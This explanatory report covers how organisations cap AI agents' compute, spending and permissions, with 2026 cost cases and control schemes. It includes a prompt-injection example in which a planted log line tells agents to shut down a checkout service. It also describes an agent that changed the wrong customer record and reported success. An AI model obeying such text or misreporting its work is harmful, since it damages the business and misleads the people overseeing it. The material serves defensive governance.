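# Governing the compute, spending and permissions of autonomous AI agents

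## What organisations allocate to AI agents and why it became hard to control

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps, calling software tools and acting on the results, with little human direction between steps. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent asked to fix a bug will search the code, edit a file, run the tests, read the error message and try again, perhaps fifty times, before it reports back. By 2026 companies were using agents mostly to write software and increasingly to answer customers, and they had to decide how much compute and money the agents could use and what they were allowed to do.

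Organisations give an AI agent compute, spending authority and permissions. Compute is the use of models and machines, which suppliers usually bill by the token, the small unit of text that a language model reads or writes. A compute budget limits how much an agent, task or team may use in a period. Spending authority lets the agent commit the organisation's money to outside parties, up to stated limits. A permission lets the agent read, change, send, buy or delete something.

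### A purchasing agent

Suppose a manufacturer puts an AI agent in charge of restocking spare parts. The agent needs compute to read the stock list, compare catalogues and write to suppliers. It needs spending authority, say $2,000 an order and $20,000 a month. It also needs permission to see the stock database, send mail from the purchasing department's address and log in to suppliers' websites.

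Compute, spending authority and permissions can each cause problems independently. An agent with too much compute can run up a bill comparing bearings without buying any. One with too much spending authority can fill the warehouse with the wrong bearings while using very few tokens. One with overly broad permissions can delete the stock database, and the damage won't appear on any invoice. Compute and money also run out as the agent uses them, but a permission can be used repeatedly without being depleted.

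Compute, spending and permissions can also be converted into one another. If the purchasing agent may spend $2,000 on an order, it can rent a cloud server or subscribe to a second AI service, which gives it compute outside its compute budget. If it may create accounts on suppliers' websites, it can open one that offers thirty days' credit, which in effect lets it spend money. If it may start other AI agents, it can multiply all three at once. So a company that caps tokens but overlooks account creation limits the agent less than it thinks.

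### Why the bills are hard to plan

An ordinary software licence is priced per user, so a firm with 400 staff can work out its annual bill in advance. IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills* compares AI spending to a utility meter, where the bill depends on usage. With an AI agent, the customer does not directly control that usage, because the agent decides how many steps to take.

Each of those steps typically costs more than the last, because the model rereads the record so far: the instructions, its earlier attempts and whatever the tools returned. If every step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, the model reads about 110,000 tokens in a task of 10 steps (2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 10)) and about 10.1 million in a task of 100 steps, roughly ninety times as many. Suppliers discount text that the model has recently processed, which reduces the bill, but an agent stuck in a loop still gets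 more expensive with each step, unlike a slow employee. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Cloud Costs Are Making Enterprise Budgets Harder to Predict* (2026) attributes most of the cost of agentic tasks to these input tokens, and cites research from Microsoft in which the same task took up to 30 times as many tokens on one run as on another.

Not all agents are started by people. The business newspaper Mint described AI agents that build their own agents, each with a record to reread. Companies also add agents to monitor other agents. Eric Syphard of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton told IT Brew that some customers spent more on these monitoring agents, and on storing the resulting data, than on the original application. A single request can also incur charges on several platforms. Patrick Anderson of the consultancy Protiviti gave the example of asking Microsoft's Copilot for last night's sales.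 Copilot fetches them from Salesforce, finds a problem and opens a ticket in ServiceNow, and all three platforms charge by use.

### The overspending of 2026

The best-known case is Uber, which said in April that it had spent its annual AI budget in four months, according to Mint. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the budget for AI coding tools. Uber had been urging employees to use the tools and ranking them on an internal leaderboard. In *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, the programmer Willison (2026) found the overrun unsurprising, because Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become. Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026) talked to more than 50 customers of AI companies for *TokenBudgeting*. They called the stories about Uber and Meta overstated and blamed poor incentives that they had not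 found elsewhere.

Uber later gave a more positive account. *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, wrote in August that four times as many employees were using frontier AI tools and that the cost per token had fallen. Naga credited better reuse of already processed text, a change of default model settings and letting engineers see their own costs. Uber had also capped spending per employee. Naga did not say whether total use had gone up or down, so the total bill could have risen even though each token cost less.

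The largest figure is the least well sourced. An AI consultant told Axios, for *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* (2026), that a client had spent half a billion dollars in a single month without usage limits on its employees' licences for Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Nobody has named the client or the consultant. Retellings such as Tom's Hardware's *Mystery company accidentally blew $500 million on Claude AI* rely on that one sentence in the Axios article.

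A better-documented bill comes from AI agents working largely alone. In May the developer Peter Steinberger, who works for OpenAI, posted a screenshot showing $1,305,088.81 of OpenAI usage in 30 days. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* reports that a team of three had been running about 100 instances of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on the open-source project OpenClaw. The agents reviewed proposed changes, scanned for security holes, merged duplicate bug reports and wrote fixes. They consumed 603 billion tokens over 7.6 million requests, or about 79,000 tokens a request and $13,000 an agent. Steinberger said that switching off a faster, more expensive mode would have cut the cost to around $300,000, so speed accounted for more than three quarters of the bill. The spending was extravagant but tracked. OpenAI covered all of it, and Steinberger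 described the project as research into how people would build software if tokens cost nothing.

How typical is any of this? Ramp, which issues corporate cards and manages expenses, publishes the broadest figures. They come from more than 70,000 businesses and, as TechInformed lists them, cover model subscriptions, coding agents, tokens and rented processors. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, gives these monthly amounts for October 2026:

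| Firms, by AI spending per employee | AI spending per employee, October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Median firm | $16.32 |
| Top 10% | $801 |
| Top 1% (median within the group) | $10,200 |

The typical firm was spending about the price of a lunch, so it had no AI budget crisis, despite the headlines. By Kharazian's count, 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. The table also allows a rough check on the half-billion-dollar month. At the top group's rate, a company would need about 49,000 employees to spend that much, which is possible for a giant company but hard to believe of any other.

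The top figure is uncertain, though. Ramp's number for July rose from $7,400 in *Cracks in the AI Thesis* to $7,976 in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* and $9,873 in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, as late transactions came in and Ramp added more AI vendors to the count. The surge from the early summer figure to October's is therefore partly due to a change of method.

### Prices fall, use rises

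By autumn, token prices had fallen and growth in spending had slowed. Ramp's effective price per million tokens, an average over what its customers bought, fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September, and Kharazian reported a further drop of 21% in a month. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) describes the same decline in public price indexes. Ramp's customers increased their spending on tokens by 42% in July but by only 1.5% over August and September, according to *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September*, a UA.News summary of TechCrunch reporting. According to the same summary, growth picked up to 8.9% between 23 September and 23 October, while Kharazian put October's rise in all AI spending at 1.65%. These figures cover different periods and measures, so it is too early to say that spending has levelled off.

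Token use kept growing throughout. A company whose bill stays flat while the price falls by 21% is buying about 27% more tokens. Over a longer period, Rogelberg cites a finding by the consultancy Bain that token costs halved in the year to December 2025 while consumption grew by 450%, which implies a bill 2.75 times as large. Cheaper tokens have so far given companies some time, but companies still need compute budgets.

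Most of this spending still comes from people using AI tools. Employees' use accounts for Uber's overrun and the half-billion-dollar month, and only Steinberger's bill came from agents running largely on their own. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Stevens (2026) looked for autonomous agents in Ramp's figures by checking weekend use. Agents that work around the clock would push Sunday's share of weekly tokens towards one seventh, or 14.3%. That share was 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 and had fallen to 6.3% by the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card purchases. Stevens concludes that employees start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

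Heffernan's *Industrialising Intelligence* cites a figure that seems to contradict this. The investment firm Menlo Ventures reports that AI agents generate 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Menlo owns a stake in OpenRouter, and OpenRouter's users don't represent businesses in general. But the two numbers can both be right, because OpenRouter classifies traffic by signs such as how often it involves tool calls. A coding agent that an engineer launches on a Tuesday morning counts as an agent there and as weekday office work at Ramp. The weekend test can also miss unsupervised agents, since an agent that answers business customers will do little work on Sundays whether or not anyone supervises it. Such agents would show up in customer service, whose share of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3%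 in October.

### Delegation and control

Economists studied the underlying difficulty long before AI agents existed. In the principal-agent problem, one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent, which in economics can be an employee or contractor as well as software). Delegation is difficult because the two have different aims, the agent knows things that the principal does not (hidden information), and the principal cannot fully observe what the agent does (hidden action).

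All three appear in the spare-parts example. A human buyer might favour a supplier who sends gifts. An AI agent has no use for gifts, but one instructed to prevent shortages may buy far too much. Both are cases of misalignment, a difference between what the agent in effect pursues and what its principal wants. The AI agent also knows more than the manager about what is on offer, because it has read forty catalogues that the manager hasn't. The manager sees the order but not the three hundred steps behind it. Those steps are probably all in a log, so the agent's actions are hidden here mostly because there are so many of them.

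Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, stress that delegation is worthwhile only if the agent has enough discretion to use its better knowledge, its skill or its spare time, a point they say traditional principal-agent theory tends to neglect. The same discretion lets the agent do damage when its aims diverge from the principal's, but removing it would also remove the benefit of delegating. *Aligned with Whom* also explains that an employer takes a worker's aims as given and designs incentives around them, whereas the maker of an AI system has to give it aims. The maker can fail by misjudging what the principal wants, by conveying it badly, or by building a system that turns the right goal into the wrong actions. A company that rents its model from a supplier can neither retrain the model nor motivate it with pay, so it has to rely mostly on instructions, limits and monitoring.

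In management, control is the process by which managers ensure that the people under them carry out the intended strategy. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites this usage but defines control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. To have control in this sense, an organisation must be able to revise its goals, to sense what is happening, decide and intervene, and to cope with disturbances. The goals of its parts must also fit the goals of the whole.

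By that standard, the cases of 2026 look different. Uber rewarded the use of tools although it wanted better products, and it kept using a budget from 2025 in the conditions of 2026. The unnamed company, if the story is true, had no way to intervene before the bill arrived. Steinberger's team stayed in control while spending $1.3 million.

### Five positions

Proposals for allocating compute, money and permissions to AI agents fall into roughly five groups. Some people would give each agent a fixed amount of compute and money, with a hard limit that stops it or a soft limit that only triggers a warning. Others put permissions first and apply least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the permissions its present task needs. A third group would replace the fixed annual budget with adaptive planning, releasing resources as needs arise and revising forecasts every few weeks. Some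 economists and computer scientists would have agents bid against one another for scarce resources, so that prices determine the allocation. Others would set tighter limits on an agent the more its aims may differ from its principal's.

In practice, companies combine these positions. Where the positions conflict, the disagreement is largely about three questions of fact. The first is whether anyone can forecast what an agent will need. Fixed limits set in advance and rolling forecasts both depend on this, though rolling forecasts look less far ahead. The second is whether relative targets, which measure performance against peers or competitors, work better than fixed numbers. Adaptive planners tend to think they do, though Uber's leaderboard was a kind of relative target. The third is whether limits and human approval still work when an agent meets an obstacle or a reviewer faces the two-hundredth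 request of the day.

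## The case for fixed limits on compute and spending

A limit set in advance caps what a company can lose. The manufacturer with the spare-parts agent can't predict what the agent will buy in March, but with a spending limit of $20,000 a month, it knows the most it can lose on purchases that month. The cap is the same whether the agent misreads a catalogue, gets stuck in a loop or pays a fraudulent supplier. An auditor can check compliance by comparing the limit with a log. When separate software enforces the limit, it holds even if the agent ignores its instructions. A spending limit doesn't protect the stock database, which needs a limit on permissions.

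*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) retells the story of a team that ran four research agents with no budget and no stopping rule. Two of the agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, until an invoice for $47,000 arrived. At an average of about $4,270 a day, a hard daily limit of $200 would have stopped the pair after a little over an hour. Even if nobody had noticed and the limit had reset every midnight, the eleven days would have cost $2,200.

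Smaller overruns are easy to find. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from the public bug reports of 21 agent software projects. The most expensive case cost one user about $2,150. The collection shows that overruns recur in independently built software, but not how common they are, because Khan searched for complaints about cost. Khan also found no case in which anything stopped the overrun before a user paid for it. This is partly to be expected, since people rarely file bug reports about charges they avoided.

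### Why an alert comes too late

Companies have long set budgets for cloud computing, usually as soft limits that send an email when spending passes a threshold. Microsoft's guidance for its Foundry platform compares such an alert to a smoke detector and argues that an AI agent also needs a circuit breaker to stop it. Alerts depend on billing data, which arrive late. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, typically updates the data behind its budget alerts every 8 to 12 hours. The two agents in the $47,000 story were spending about $178 an hour, so they could have spent about $2,100 in the 12 hours before the first alert went out. If someone had read the email and stopped them then, the loss would still have been far smaller than it was after eleven days. Steinberger's hundred coding agents, at about $1,800 an hour, would have spent nearly $22,000 in the same 12 hours.

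A limit checked on every request takes effect before the bill arrives. The agent's calls to the model pass through a gateway, a server that counts tokens and can refuse a call. Microsoft's gateway rejects calls when a project exceeds its tokens-per-minute limit or uses up its quota for the hour, day, week, month or year. If an agent gets stuck in a loop and uses up the quota, the gateway refuses its next call.

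AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends putting these checks outside the agent's own loop, so that someone who manipulates the agent's instructions can't switch them off. It also recommends several limits at once:

- A limit per step (AWS calls it a cycle) catches a single runaway loop.
- A limit per task catches ordinary-looking steps that add up to too much work on one request.
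- A limit per day catches use that stays high across many tasks.

AWS adds caps on tool calls and on the growth of the agent's record. Each tool call costs money twice, once for the call itself and again for the model to read what the tool returns.

Limiting the number of steps an agent takes doesn't reliably limit its spending, because the cost of a step varies. Khan ran a retry loop under a spending cap of about half a cent with several popular agent frameworks, some of which limit only the number of steps or turns. With the most verbose model, spending under those frameworks reached 1,395% of the cap.

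Tokens are an imperfect unit too. Microsoft concedes that its gateway counts tokens while finance departments plan in dollars, and that prices differ between models. Steinberger's tokens would have cost less than a quarter as much without the fast mode, but they would have counted the same toward a token limit. AWS and Microsoft sell the computing power as well as the controls, and neither gives figures on how well the controls work.

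### Agent Contracts

Ye and Tan offer the most developed scheme for fixed limits. An agent gets a seven-part contract, C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ), before it starts. The right-hand column shows how each part applies to the spare-parts agent.

| Part | What it sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I, input | What the agent receives, and in what form | A part number and a quantity above zero |
| O, output | The form and minimum quality of the result | An order with supplier, price and delivery date |
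| S, skills | The tools the agent may use | Catalogue search, email, suppliers' websites |
| R, resources | A budget for each resource | 100,000 tokens, 50 web searches, $2,000 |
| T, time | The start and the maximum duration | Four hours from 9 a.m. |
| Φ, success criteria | Conditions, each with a weight | Right part 0.6, fair price 0.3, fast delivery 0.1 |
| Ψ, termination | Events that end the contract regardless of success | A budget runs out, time is up, the manager cancels |

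The agent fulfils the contract when the total weight of the conditions it has met reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the right part at a fair price is enough, even if it arrives late.

A contract begins as a draft and becomes active once the resources are available. It then ends in one of four states. It is fulfilled if the agent succeeds in time and within budget, violated if any resource reaches its budget first, expired if time runs out, and terminated if someone cancels it. The budgets don't offset one another, so an agent limited to 50 web searches violates the contract on the fiftieth, even with 70,000 tokens left. Ye and Tan measure how close an agent is to stopping by the largest share it has used of any budget or of its time. An agent that has used 30% of its tokens, 84% of its searches and half its time is at 84%, so a soft limit of 80% would already have produced a warning.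 Because each contract has a single final state, an auditor can see from the log why the agent stopped.

Agents that start other agents need a further rule. The parent gives each new agent a sub-contract with its own budget, and these budgets together may not exceed the parent's. An agent with 100,000 tokens can start ten helpers, but they have to share the 100,000. The same rule applies to any agents that the helpers start.

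Ye and Tan describe three ways to divide the budget after setting aside a reserve, typically 10 to 15%, for coordination and surprises. The parent can divide the rest in proportion to each task's estimated difficulty, equally if it has no estimate, or by negotiation, in which the agents request amounts and a coordinator caps them. Suppose the purchasing task has 100,000 tokens and a 10% reserve, which leaves 90,000 for three agents. If the estimated difficulties are 3, 2 and 1, a proportional split gives the agents 45,000, 30,000 and 15,000 tokens, while an equal split gives them 30,000 each. Under negotiation, if the agents request 60,000, 30,000 and 20,000 tokens and the coordinator caps each request at 40,000, they receive 40,000, 30,000 and 20,000.

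| Agent | Proportional | Equal | Negotiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches catalogues | 45,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| Compares offers | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Writes the order | 15,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Reserve | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Unused budget goes back into a shared pool, so the agents' shares can change while the total stays fixed. Suppose the first agent under the proportional division finishes after 33,000 tokens and returns 12,000, which raises the pool from 10,000 to 22,000. The second agent needs 38,000 tokens, so it draws 8,000 from the pool and leaves 14,000. The third uses 12,000 and returns 3,000. The task has used 83,000 tokens, and 17,000 remain in the pool.

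### What the experiments show

In the main experiment, Ye and Tan gave 70 programming problems to a pair of agents, one writing code and the other testing it and asking for revisions. The pair attempted each problem twice. In the limited condition, the agents had 50,000 tokens, at most three rounds of revision and regular messages about the remaining budget. In the other, they had no token limit, no budget messages and up to six rounds.

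| | No token limit | Limited |
|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens per problem | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Mean rounds | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Mean model calls | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

Token use fell by 90%. The limited agents solved 37 problems, compared with 42. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but that doesn't show equal quality. The range of effects compatible with the results, estimated from the p-value, runs from a loss of about 16 percentage points to a gain of about 2.

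It is also doubtful that the token limit produced the saving. The variance in the limited condition was so small that a single run of 50,000 tokens would have roughly tripled it, so no run can have reached the limit. The saving must have come from the lower cap on rounds, the messages about the budget, or both, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Without the limits, the standard deviation was about twice the mean, which implies that a few enormous runs, the kind a hard limit is meant to stop, used most of the tokens.

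A second experiment tested the rule on sub-budgets. For each of 50 topics, a coordinating agent divided up to 100,000 tokens among a researcher, an analyst and a report writer. Ye and Tan count no violations in the 50 trials, although in one of them an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software halted it. This did not count as a violation because the rule covers only the tokens allocated, which software can add up before any agent starts work, and not the tokens used. The supplier reports a call's token use only after the call returns, so a monitor can block the next call but not the one in progress. The 16,000-token overrun would have more than used up a 15% reserve.

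### Stopping before the budget runs out

The price of a purchase is known in advance, so software can reject a $2,300 order for bearings before it goes out. For compute, software can instead reserve money before each call, much as a hotel places a hold on a guest's credit card. It estimates the most the call could cost from the length of the input and the maximum length of the answer. It subtracts that amount from the budget, or refuses the call if too little is left. When the call returns, it refunds the difference between the estimate and the actual cost. In *Agent libOS*, Zhang (2026) builds this sequence into a runtime for AI agents, with budgets at each level of a hierarchy of agents.

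In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) argues that controls on AI agents should predict resource use and intervene before the budget runs out. Operating systems traditionally kill a program once it exceeds its limit, but by then an agent may have run up a large bill or done something irreversible.

Khan's tests show how much the timing matters. On a retry loop with a cap of two cents, five existing setups overspent in all 30 runs. Some only counted steps, and the others checked the cost after each call. Reserving budget before the call prevented overspending in every run. The 30 runs were nearly identical because Khan had turned off the model's randomness, but 160 more varied runs also stayed under their caps. A single agent doesn't need elaborate software for this, since a four-line counter did as well as Khan's own 1,180-line program. In a separate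 comparison, Agent Contracts also stayed under the cap.

Fixed limits need more care when several agents share one budget. Khan gave three agents a joint budget of 60 units, with each call costing 23. In every run, all three checked the balance at the same moment, saw enough left for their own call and went ahead, spending 69. Letting only one agent at a time check and reserve stopped the overspending, but then only one of the three agents could run. Each had to reserve 31 units, so two reservations would have come to 62, even though the budget could have covered two calls. Microsoft acknowledges that simultaneous requests to its own gateway can also push use slightly over the limit.

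Such caution wastes budget. Khan's default estimate reserves four to six times the real cost. In a live test with 40 tasks and a cap of five cents, the software completed 22 tasks and refused 18. It left almost a cent unspent, enough for about five more tasks, because the worst-case estimate for the next task was higher than the balance. Counting the tokens exactly beforehand brings the reservation close to the real cost but adds roughly one to two seconds to each call. Neither method works reliably for models that reason before they answer, which is a large gap because coding agents commonly use them. Suppliers bill for these models' hidden reasoning, which the cap on the answer's length doesn't cover.

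### What companies do

The limits companies have made public mostly apply to employees who use AI agents. Citing unnamed insiders, Gurman reports in *Apple lowers internal AI usage budgets in move to reduce spending* that Apple cut the daily cap for some engineers from $300 to $200 in October 2026. Apple was planning to go as low as $100 for some engineering teams, and senior leaders can grant exemptions. Over 21 working days, $200 a day comes to $4,200 a month, about five times what the top 10% of Ramp's customers spend per employee.

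Lung (2026), in *Uber caps staff use of AI coding tools after blowing its budget*, reports that Uber capped spending at $1,500 a month for each employee on each coding tool, so an engineer with three tools could spend $4,500 a month before needing permission to spend more. By August, the company was describing a softer system. Medisetty (2026), in *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale*, writes that Uber wanted "to avoid imposing strict caps". Each engineer now has one spending tier across all interactive tools, gets alerts at 50, 80 and 100% of expected spending, and needs a manager's approval to move up a tier. Agents that run without an engineer at the keyboard have separate tiers.

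Medisetty also reports what happened to Uber's total bill, which the company's technology chief had left unclear. Total spending has been roughly stable since April, although weekly requests by agents grew 9.4 times between February and August. Medisetty attributes the stable spending to technical savings like those the technology chief had listed, along with leaner tool descriptions, so caps can't explain much of it. A fixed threshold of 400,000 tokens did help, however. *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026) describes it as a cap on interactive sessions, but in Medisetty's account the software condenses the agent's record when it reaches that size, and the session continues.

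According to Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping*, the media agency PMG allows each employee $50 a day. Anyone who hits the cap more than once may get a larger budget or advice on using a different model, and PMG values the conversation as a chance for human review. Brainlabs, another agency, prefers what it calls checkpoints. An employee who uses up one tier's budget shows their work to the department head, who moves them to a higher tier if the work is good. The security company Palo Alto Networks, where more than 6,000 engineers use AI coding tools daily, sets budgets for teams but not for individuals. Its India head, Swapna Bapat, told Financial Express that individual quotas risk stifling innovation. A team budget lets a heavy user draw on what colleagues leave unspent, much like the shared pool in Agent Contracts, but it also lets one runaway agent use up everyone's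 share.

### Rationing useful work

Bapat's worry is the main objection to fixed limits, and Ye and Tan's results give it some support. In a third experiment, they tested a model on 50 logic puzzles under three sets of limits. Here the limits did constrain the model and lowered its accuracy. It solved 70% of the puzzles with no extended reasoning and 30 seconds per puzzle, and 86% with medium reasoning and 90 seconds.

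The programming experiment shows the same thing in dollars. The limits saved about 2.2 million tokens over the 70 problems, worth roughly $1.50 at the average price Ramp's customers paid in September. The limited agents also solved five fewer problems. That gap may be due to chance, but if the limits caused even one of those failures, the saving was worthwhile only if an engineer could solve that problem for less than about $1.50.

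Defenders of caps answer that scarcity makes people choose better. John Campbell of the agency Roast told Digiday that the agency's cap had stopped some employees from using AI for repetitive tasks that ordinary software does better. This is a manager's impression, not a measurement, and it concerns people, who can tell which of their tasks matter. A more convincing reply is that organizations can set the limit well above normal use and provide a quick way to raise it. Apple's $300 cap seems to have worked like this, since some employees told Gurman that few of their colleagues used the full amount. But a cap that few people reach saves little money, and Gurman reports that the savings from Apple's cut are unclear.

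A company therefore has to decide whether it wants a limit to stop runaway agents or to cut its bill. The case for fixed limits is much stronger for stopping runaway agents, because the limit can be set at several times normal use. Choosing it then takes only a rough estimate of what the agent needs, and it almost never interrupts useful work. A limit meant to cut the bill has to be close to normal use, where every forecasting error either wastes money or stops a good task.

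### Losing an agent's progress

Stopping an agent can also destroy work the company has already paid for. Foster points out that it may discard unfinished plans and what the agent has learned about the task. If the spare-parts agent has compared 38 of 40 catalogues when it reaches its limit, restarting from scratch costs almost as much again.

One remedy is to slow the agent down before cutting it off. AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* recommends throttling, or allowing fewer calls per minute as the budget shrinks, so that agents still finish their tasks, but later. Throttling suits a busy day, but an agent stuck in a loop would waste the same money more slowly, and AWS keeps the hard cutoff for loops. Foster proposes that the agent itself adapt as its budget runs down, by simplifying its approach, accepting lower quality or asking for more budget. This relies on the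 agent's cooperation, which hard limits were meant to make unnecessary, and a shrinking budget may also change how much risk the agent takes.

Saving the work is more dependable. AWS advises pausing long tasks at set points and saving the agent's state until someone decides whether to continue, change or end the task. Resuming costs money because the model has to reread the record of the task so far. Medisetty says recently processed text is billed at a tenth of the normal rate, but the discount expires within an hour under Uber's settings. If an agent with a 400,000-token record waits overnight for approval, its first call the next morning is billed at the full rate for the whole record.

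If a hard limit cuts off a purchasing agent after it sends an order but before it records it, the agent may order the same bearings again when it resumes, and the company may pay twice. Zhang's system guards against this after a crash by recording each outside action before carrying it out. If the result is missing when the agent restarts, the system marks the outcome as unknown and doesn't blindly repeat the action. A hard limit on a purchasing agent needs the same safeguard.

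## The case for narrow permissions

The spare-parts agent would need only one command and less than a cent's worth of tokens to delete the stock database. Budgets limit harm that builds up with use but do little to prevent harm from a single cheap action, so some people would decide what an AI agent may do before deciding how much it may spend.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) argues for giving narrow permissions to agents that manage servers using Kubernetes, software that runs a company's programs across many machines. In its example, an attacker uses a line in a log to instruct any agent that reads it to free up capacity by cutting the checkout service to zero copies. If the agent obeys, the shop can't take orders. The attacker needs no password, because the agent uses its own. Training and instructions make this mistake less likely but don't guarantee that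 an agent will avoid it, so the paper recommends that companies set permissions as if an attacker already controlled the agent.

The same framework caps tokens and spending. Podala Narasimha expects runaway loops to be the most common harm, since they need no attacker. Narrow permissions mainly guard against the rarer accidents and attacks that do far more damage.

### Least privilege, one task at a time

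Companies have long applied least privilege to employees, usually by job. A payroll clerk, for example, can see salaries but not sales contracts, and keeps that access for years. Podala Narasimha would grant an agent's permissions by task instead. While the spare-parts agent compares catalogues, it needs to read the stock list and suppliers' websites. It doesn't need permission to order until it has found something to order.

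The agent has its own identity and doesn't borrow an administrator's account. Its credential works for one system and expires soon. If it acts for an employee, the credential names both, and the system allows only what both may do. A trainee who can't open supplier contracts therefore can't use the agent to open them. Without this rule, the agent becomes what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program with broad rights that someone with fewer rights can use to get around their limits. The software that runs the tools keeps the passwords, so the agent never sees them and can't leak them.

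Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Podala Narasimha borrows a rule of thumb, popularised by Willison, that serious harm usually requires an agent to read untrusted material, have access to something sensitive, and be able to send information out or change things. Removing any one of these for a session limits the damage. The spare-parts agent reads suppliers' web pages and sends them email, so it shouldn't also be able to open the payroll.

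### Grading permissions by action and place

Podala Narasimha grades permissions by what an action does and where it happens, such as in staging (a test copy of the live system) or production (the live system).

| Action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe (read) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose (draft a change, do a dry run) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the change before it takes effect |
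| Act (change something) | Automatic | Notify someone | Needs approval |
| Destroy (delete) | Needs approval | Needs approval | Forbidden |

Enforcing narrow permissions takes more than a list of permitted tools, because whether a command is harmful often depends on its details. For example, a command that sets a service to three copies is routine, but the same command shuts the service down if the number is zero. A gateway therefore checks both the tool and the values the agent submits. The Kubernetes control software then repeats the most important checks, in case someone misconfigures the gateway or the agent gets around it.

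When an action needs approval, the gateway holds it and shows a person exactly what will happen. The approval is tied to a digital fingerprint of the tool and its values, and it expires. If a manager approves 40 bearings at $48 each, the agent can't use that approval for 400 bearings, or for the same order next month.

Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how well any of this works. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) describes one company's experience in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Dayos, which sells office automation software, uses an agent for its own IT support tickets. The company first scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, with regular audits afterwards.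 For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. It doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes and live deployments.

Dayos says the switch saves $121,000 a year in licences, but the case study gives no error rates. The percentages also make the boundaries look easier to draw than they are. Dayos lets the agent handle access requests automatically and bars it from changing permissions, yet granting an access request usually means changing someone's permissions. The user who filed the ticket confirms the agent's proposal, which is hardly an independent check when that user is asking for access.

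### The Bounded Autonomy test

Restrictions can help an agent complete more tasks. In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 25 tasks in a customer-management application, using a control layer they had built themselves. The agent completed 23 tasks with the controls on and 17 with three of them off: hiding actions the user may not take, checking inputs before execution, and asking a person to confirm sensitive steps.

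| Type of task | Restricted | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| Action the user may not take | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Request with missing details | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Ambiguous name | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Several steps in a row | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Record in another workspace | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Routine task | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Action not yet released to the agent | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The application's own permission checks stayed on for both versions of the agent and blocked every action the user had no right to take, which counted as success. Both versions therefore ran under least privilege, and the restricted agent's lead came almost entirely from asking which customer the user meant and from pausing before multi-step work. When a user asked to update John's phone number and there were three Johns, the unrestricted agent picked one, changed the wrong record and reported success. No permission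 rule would have caught this, because the user was allowed to edit all three records.

All six differences favour the restricted agent, which is unlikely to happen by chance (p ≈ 0.03 on a sign test). But each task ran only once in each condition, and Sohail and Haider designed most of them to provoke the failures their controls address. People also stepped in on eight of the restricted agent's tasks and none of the unrestricted agent's, so part of the gain came from human help. The controls added about 1.5 seconds to a routine action. The test is decent evidence that well-designed controls needn't greatly reduce the useful work an agent does, at least with a weak model, but it provides little evidence about narrow permissions in themselves.

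### Proving to a supplier that the agent may pay

A company's own software can look up an agent's permissions, but a supplier can't, so it needs other evidence that the agent may spend the company's money. A payment mandate, which is a digitally signed statement of what the agent may buy and how much it may pay, can provide that evidence. Google published a leading format, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in 2025. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines one mandate for the purchase, which the merchant checks, and another for the payment, which goes to the companies that handle the money.

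If the manager is present, she sees the final cart and approves it. Otherwise she signs an open mandate, which sets limits for a purchase the agent hasn't yet found. For example, on Monday she might sign a mandate, valid until Wednesday, that authorises one order of a certain bearing for up to $2,000.

1. On Tuesday the agent fills a cart for $1,850, and the supplier signs its contents and price.
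2. The agent signs closed mandates for this cart with its own key. They contain a fingerprint of the supplier's signed cart, so nobody can swap the goods or the price afterwards.
3. The firm that holds the company's payment details checks the payment against the manager's limits and issues a credential for it.
4. The supplier checks the cart against her conditions and starts the payment. Both sides of the transaction return signed receipts.

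If the supplier or the payment firm can't tell whether a condition holds, it can send the purchase back to the manager for approval, according to AP2's documentation.

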